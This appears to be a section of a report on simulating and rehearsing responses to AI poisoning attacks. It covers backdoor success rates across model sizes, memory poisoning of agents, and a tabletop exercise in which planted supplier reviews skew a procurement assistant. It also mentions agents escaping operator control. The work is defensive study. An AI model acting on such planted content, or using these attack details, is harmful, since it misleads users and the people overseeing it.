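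Real incidents become harder to replay as companies fix their products. Microsoft could no longer reproduce some memory attacks that others had reported. After NPR told Microsoft which queries had failed, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. If a replay on a current product fails, the simulation may be wrong or the company may have fixed the flaw. To tell which, the team needs the version in use at the time of the incident, but outsiders can rarely get old versions of commercial chatbots.

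### Testing a copy of the live system

The travel company has an advantage over outside auditors because it can copy its own assistant. The copy should have the same model version, standing instructions, search settings, memory system and monitors, but invented customers and no outside connections. Before planting any poison, the team runs several hundred ordinary requests through the copy and compares the results with the live system's logs. If the copy reads different pages or saves more notes, it is missing something.

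The comparison needs repeated runs. When GDI asked Mistral's model the same question eight times, the answers ranged from rejecting the claim to stating it as fact. Two identical systems could look different if the team compared only one answer from each. Citations are also an incomplete record of the sources an assistant used. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes searched the web without citing anything, so GDI had to infer its sources from the text of the answers. In its own copy, the team can log every page the assistant opens.

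### Changing the mix of questions and the length of the history

Even a perfect copy gives a misleading rate if the test questions differ from customers' questions. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, ten of the 13 prompts were narrow, and chatbots cited Pravda in 10.6% of their answers to those ten. If only 1% of real questions were that narrow, and the others never led to a citation, the overall rate would be about 0.1% instead of 8%.

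The audit included only 96 answers to the broader prompts and found no citations in them. Even if the answers are independent, this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so the overall rate could also be that high. Testing more of these common prompts would reduce the uncertainty far more than testing additional narrow ones.

Google made a similar objection to NPR's test, calling the queries "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. Even if that's true, the failures matter, because someone checking a rumour about a small town may have few other sources. The team should report the rate for each kind of question and an average weighted by how often customers ask each kind.

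Eastmere is a data void, so a successful attack there is weak evidence that a prankster could change what an assistant says about Paris. The team can test how much the void matters by adding 10, 100 and then 1,000 honest pages about Eastmere's cafés and seeing when the tea recommendations stop.

The team should also copy the spread of the assistant's memory sizes among real customers, because attacks on Letta in *MemoryDojo* no longer succeeded once its memory was filled with old conversations. Suppose an attack succeeds in 15% of tasks for new customers, who have few stored conversations, and never succeeds for established customers. If new customers account for a tenth of all tasks, the average success rate is only 1.5%, but the company still has a serious problem with new customers.

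### From small models to large ones

One reason to extrapolate to larger models is that neither Souly and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues found them to be safer. The trend in Hu and colleagues' results is also fairly regular over small increases in model size. With the natural trigger, success per attempt was 0.7% at 0.6 billion parameters and 10.9% at 1.7 billion. If the log-odds of success (the logarithm of successes divided by failures) rise by the same amount with each doubling in size, the rate at 4 billion should be 56%. The measured rate was 50.9%. The close match is encouraging, but it may be partly luck because results varied so much across the three runs at each size.

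Longer extrapolations are much less reliable. For the planted trigger, the rates at the three sizes were 0.1%, 0.4% and 1.8%. Extending the same kind of curve to 400 billion parameters gives about 95%. If the trend levelled off just above 4 billion, the rate would stay near 2%. Three points are too few to distinguish these possibilities, which lead to opposite decisions about whether the attack is urgent.

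The model in NIST's example has 520 billion parameters and 11 trillion training tokens, both about 40 times the figures for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained. Centrum.cz's claim that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model of any size goes well beyond what their experiment tested.

These experiments also tested simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish, that nothing else in the training data contradicted. A campaign to make a model repeat a false political claim has to compete with honest reporting and fact-checks. NPR cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others suggesting that fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve a model's answers. A small experiment that leaves such articles out could overstate the attacker's chances.

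Outsiders also know little about how the leading developers filter their data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a technical report on an open multilingual model, says that its developers removed the Pravda network's domains from the training data and that, to their knowledge, nobody had done this before. Such a filter would stop a simulated attacker who used only known domains. NewsGuard points out that the network keeps adding new domains, and that blocking them does not block the original sources of its claims.

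Between pretraining and post-training, many developers add a mid-training stage that uses a smaller selection of higher-quality text. This could weaken a backdoor learned earlier. It could also strengthen one if some poisoned documents pass the stricter selection, because each would make up a larger share of the training data. A simulation without this stage can't show which effect is larger.

A developer could settle much of this by extending the *Apertus* test, in which developers planted harmless poison in their own model. The developer would need to test several doses, choose behaviours that later training wouldn't easily overwrite, and publish results measured after each stage of training.

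### Claims that a small simulation can support

| Result in a small simulation | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Several poisoned models show a backdoor and their clean twins don't | The poison caused the behaviour in models trained this way | The same number of documents would work on a leading developer's model |
| Success rises across three model sizes | The next size up is worth testing | The success rate at 100 times the size |
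| No backdoor appears in ten runs | This poison usually fails in this setting | Larger models are safe from it |
| A filter removes 95% of the planted pages | The filter catches this kind of poison in this pipeline | A model trained on the remaining pages would be safe |
| A memory attack succeeds in 20% of later tasks | This agent and memory system are vulnerable in the tested tasks | Poison would affect 20% of real customers' tasks |
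| A replay matches a past audit | The simulation can reproduce that audit's results | It can predict the effects of the next campaign |
| One defence stops more attacks than another in the same campaigns | It is the better choice against this attacker | It would still be better against an attacker who adapts |

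## Exercises for the people who must respond

A technical test can end when a monitor flags the false note about tea, but at a real company, fast detection does little good if nobody reads the alert for three weeks. Someone must then decide whether to switch the assistant off, what to tell customers who have already had bad advice, and how staff should work in the meantime.

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that organisations should test human oversight like any other security control instead of assuming it works. A wrong answer may be harmless if the reader notices the error, but a plausible error can make them miss something critical. Workload, time pressure and access to independent evidence all affect whether the reader notices. Hershkovitz's call for exercises also concerns how decision-makers behave when an AI's answers are plausible but unreliable.

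Investigators may need weeks to find out why an AI system failed, according to *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a presentation from In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Brennen therefore recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, saying what to do with the system while the cause is unknown. The organisation should also decide in advance who makes the decisions, and whether to cut an attacker off at once or keep watching. Outside help may be slow to arrive, and Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns that a vendor's contract may not oblige it to cooperate with an investigation.

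Staff may also disagree about what kind of incident they have. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published voluntary practices, including drills, for incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' control. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies' definition covers only actions that nobody instructed, and counts behaviour caused by a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as instructed. A company that used this definition to decide when to call its response team could fail to call it for most poisoning incidents.

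### Discussions, drills and wargames

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants take on roles such as manager or incident responder, talk through a developing crisis and attend a debriefing (*From Paper to Platform*, 2024). It can quickly show that two departments each expect the other to take charge, but not whether the engineers could restore last month's notes.

In a live response drill, such as Singapore's annual CIDeX, people use real tools on a simulated system. The 2025 drill had more than 250 participants, and its defenders protected digital infrastructure against live simulated attacks, according to Singapore's defence ministry (MINDEF, 2025). The 2024 drill included AI-driven attacks on a cloud system, but *Cyber Defenders Take On New Threats in Cloud and AI* (Foo, 2024) doesn't mention poisoning.

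A wargame has opposing sides, and each side's decisions change what happens next. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) takes this definition from Peter Perla's standard book on the subject. In a poisoning wargame, the opponent might plant new pages after the defenders delete the old ones. The opponent can be a machine, as in George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), where 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers faced an AI that played Russia in an Arctic conflict.

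A company new to these exercises should start with a discussion, then use a drill to check whether its staff can do what they claimed. A wargame is worth the extra trouble when the attacker's reaction could change the decision. But it makes groups harder to compare, because the opponent may act differently each time.

### The US exercises of 2024

In June 2024, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership between the US cybersecurity agency CISA and industry, ran the federal government's first AI incident exercise with private companies. More than 50 AI experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia to discuss an incident involving an AI-enabled system. Scale AI hosted a second exercise in San Francisco for more than 90 experts, including some from finance.

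The second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that use AI, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA published the finished version in January 2025 as the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a guide to voluntary information sharing.

There is little sign that either exercise rehearsed a response to poisoning. *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (Axios, 2024) reports that CISA kept the first scenario secret at the time, but the agency has since published it. CISA's summary of the series refers only to a "multistage AI incident", and Scale AI's account gives no details of the second scenario.

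Participants drew different lessons. Cisco's *Enhancing AI Security Incident Response Through Collaborative Exercises* stresses trust between companies and government, and the security of open-source models and software. Lucas, in *Thoughts*, praises the exercise but considers "information sharing" too broad a problem to solve. Organisations may already have ways to share information but stay silent because the risks seem greater than the benefits. A useful exercise should therefore make players write the warning and choose who receives it. Otherwise, they can answer "We would inform our partners" without naming the partners or admitting which system failed.

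### Exercises in 2025 and 2026

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, included poisoning in a crisis exercise for the AI Action Summit on 11 February 2025. The facilitators' briefing, ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), describes an attacker who poisons training data before the exercise begins, planting a backdoor that activates during play. The scenario includes an AI supplier and a fictional airport. According to a second ANSSI file, another attacker simultaneously uses a flaw in open-source office software to steal data and blackmail its owners. This combination is worth copying because an obvious theft can draw attention away from a model that has started to fail less visibly. The files describe the exercise's aims and plot but not how the players performed.

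Most of the other published exercises concern people who use AI to cause harm. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had groups of 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France play cabinet ministers, who had to respond to criminals using a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. At the Pentagon in April 2026, 14 technology executives discussed a scenario in which an enemy used AI to attack army networks faster than people could respond. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (U.S. Army, 2026) reports that the head of Army Cyber Command left with 19 points for improvement, but doesn't list them.

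*Infinite Potential*, from the research organisation RAND, covers seven two-hour games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, about a Chinese influence campaign that exploits public anger over AI and escalates to physical attacks. The players, who acted as senior US security officials, struggled to establish who was responsible in time to respond. An exercise on poisoning should therefore include decisions that players must make before they know who the attacker is.

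*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (Axios, 2026) describes a US Army field test of a new command system in which monitoring software automatically quarantined an application that behaved strangely, while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Some soldiers kept whiteboard maps as backups because they were still learning to use their tablets. Staff who rely on an AI assistant also need a backup that they have practised using, in case the assistant is quarantined.

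Companies publish less about their exercises. OpenAI says its teams work through a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises, according to *AI companies plot “the day after”* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios story. The article doesn't describe the scenarios or give any results. Anthropic declined to comment.

### An assistant with a favourite supplier

The travel company can write its own exercise about a second assistant, which ranks suppliers' bids. Before each ranking, the assistant searches a collection of supplier reviews that an outside data vendor maintains. Someone has planted false reviews there that praise a laundry company. Only the facilitators know this and that the laundry company was not involved.

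The reviews make false claims about punctual deliveries and give the assistant no instructions. This makes the scenario more realistic, because Xie and colleagues found that poisoning planted false facts far more often than it changed how an agent chose between options.

The players are the company's head of purchasing, a lawyer, a press officer, two engineers and an executive who can stop a contract. They receive the information in five steps:

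| Simulated time | What the players learn | What they must decide | What observers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:00 | The assistant has ranked the laundry company first for 9 of the last 12 contracts. Another contract is due for signature at 17:00 | Who is in charge, and whether to sign | Time until someone takes charge, and which explanations the group considers |
| Day 1, 11:00 | The assistant read several new reviews, but its developer also updated the model that week. When engineers repeat one request ten times, the laundry company comes first six times | Which records to preserve, and how to rank bids for now | Whether the group saves the logs before changing anything, and when manual ranking starts |
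| Day 1, 14:00 | The finance department's risk checker also rates the laundry company highly. An attachment shows that it reads the same reviews | Whether this counts as confirmation, and what to disconnect | Time to isolate the source, and which other systems the group shuts down |
| Day 2, 09:00 | The laundry company denies involvement. The data vendor refuses to release its upload records, and a losing bidder asks for an explanation | Whom to tell, what to say, and whether to exclude the laundry company | The time and wording of each message, and any accusation that goes beyond the evidence |
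| Day 3, 09:00 | Without the reviews, the laundry company comes first in two of ten repeats. Four reviews describe deliveries that never happened | Whether to restart the assistant and reopen earlier contracts | What evidence the group requires, and whether it checks past decisions |

The main trap is the risk checker, which seems to confirm the assistant's judgement even though both systems are repeating the same reviews. The facilitators should leave this fact in the attachment for the players to find. A group that disconnects only the assistant will leave the risk checker exposed. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents raised the related problem that isolating one computer may not contain a compromised agent that can reach several connected services.

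The players learn little from the supplier's denial, since a guilty company would probably deny involvement too. The laundry company is an obvious suspect because it benefits, but a rival could have planted the reviews to get it disqualified. The players can stop using the reviews without knowing who planted them, whereas excluding the laundry company would punish it for something it may not have done.

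Some groups should play a version without poison, in which the reviews are genuine and the laundry company has improved its service. Brennen cites a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, 95% of which did not involve an attacker. That count would miss undetected poisoning, but people who meet an attacker in every exercise may learn to blame one for every fault. Removing the reviews would lower the laundry company's ranking in this version too, because the assistant would no longer have the genuine praise, so the group has to check the reviews against delivery records.

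### Scoring the response

Observers measure the time to isolate the source from the first clue until neither system can read the planted reviews. A group could do well on this measure alone by switching off every computer at 09:05, so observers also count unnecessary shutdowns. These include switching off a system that doesn't read the reviews, and keeping a system off after tests have cleared it. Pausing the assistant for a few hours on day 1 is a reasonable precaution even in the version without poison, so observers should judge each decision by what the players knew when they made it. They should also count the hours of manual work and the delayed contracts.

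Observers need to write down the players' reasons as well. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a paper on what AI evaluation can learn from wargames, cites the researcher Stephen Downes-Martin, who considers the reasoning behind decisions more valuable than the decisions themselves. Two groups may disconnect the reviews in the same minute, one because it noticed the shared source and the other because it panicked. Only the first is likely to do well when the details change. A standard form, like the one RAND's note-takers used, makes groups easier to compare.

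### Taking the clues from measured results

A scriptwriter who invents the clues can easily make them too clear. The team can instead run the procurement assistant several hundred times in the closed environment, with and without the false reviews, and give players logs from those runs.

Suppose the laundry company comes first in 60% of the poisoned runs and 25% of the clean ones. Six first places in ten repeats would then be typical with poison, but not every group should see exactly six. If the facilitators draw the results at random, about one in six groups facing poison will see four or fewer first places, and about one in 13 groups without poison will see five or more. Some groups will therefore get misleading evidence, as real investigators sometimes do.

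The players can also use the measured rates to judge how confident they should be. Six first places in ten are about 15 times as likely with poison as without it. But if only one such complaint in 100 involves poison, the result raises the chance of poisoning from 1% to about 14%. That may justify delaying a contract for a day, but not a public accusation.

Delays should also be based on measurements. If training a clean comparison model takes four days, players who request one on day 1 should not get its results during this exercise.

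In a wargame, measured rates also limit the umpire's influence. *Thumb on the scale* reports Downes-Martin's warning that umpires are dominant players, not impartial controllers. It also describes the "hand wave", in which umpires lose track of their assumptions and let events break the game's own rules. If the opponent plants ten more reviews, the umpire can take the effect from simulated runs with ten more reviews instead of guessing.

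The exercise can in turn improve the simulation. If groups typically take two days after the first alarm to disconnect the assistant from the reviews, the simulated assistant should keep reading them for that long.

### How much an exercise can predict

Twenty people who reach one decision together provide one result, so even an exercise with many players has a small sample size. If none of seven groups makes a particular mistake, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of groups that would make it is still about 35%. The players may also differ from the people who would be on duty in a real incident. RAND's players included law students and academics as well as former federal officials.

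Players know that something is about to go wrong, and the facilitator gives them the next clue even if they have done nothing to uncover it. In a real case, the buyer might never count the contracts, or might raise the matter and hear nothing for a month. A company can partly test this with an unannounced drill in which a manager passes one odd ranking to a buyer during an ordinary week. Someone has to be ready to stop the drill before it affects a real contract.

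A polished exercise can be worse than none if it gives leaders false confidence. A working group on wargaming, cited in *Thumb on the scale*, considered a game invalid if it looked sound but misled the person relying on it. The travel company's exercise would mislead leaders in this way if its clues always led to the planted reviews, because any group that followed them would look competent.

There is little evidence that doing well in an exercise predicts doing well in an incident. In *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, a review meant to help university teachers, Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024) examined 140 academic papers and selected only 14 for detailed review. Research on teaching can show that students learn from an exercise without showing how they would handle a real attack. A company could gather some evidence by timing its response to ordinary AI faults,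 which are much more common than attacks, and checking whether the teams that did best in exercises also handled those faults best.
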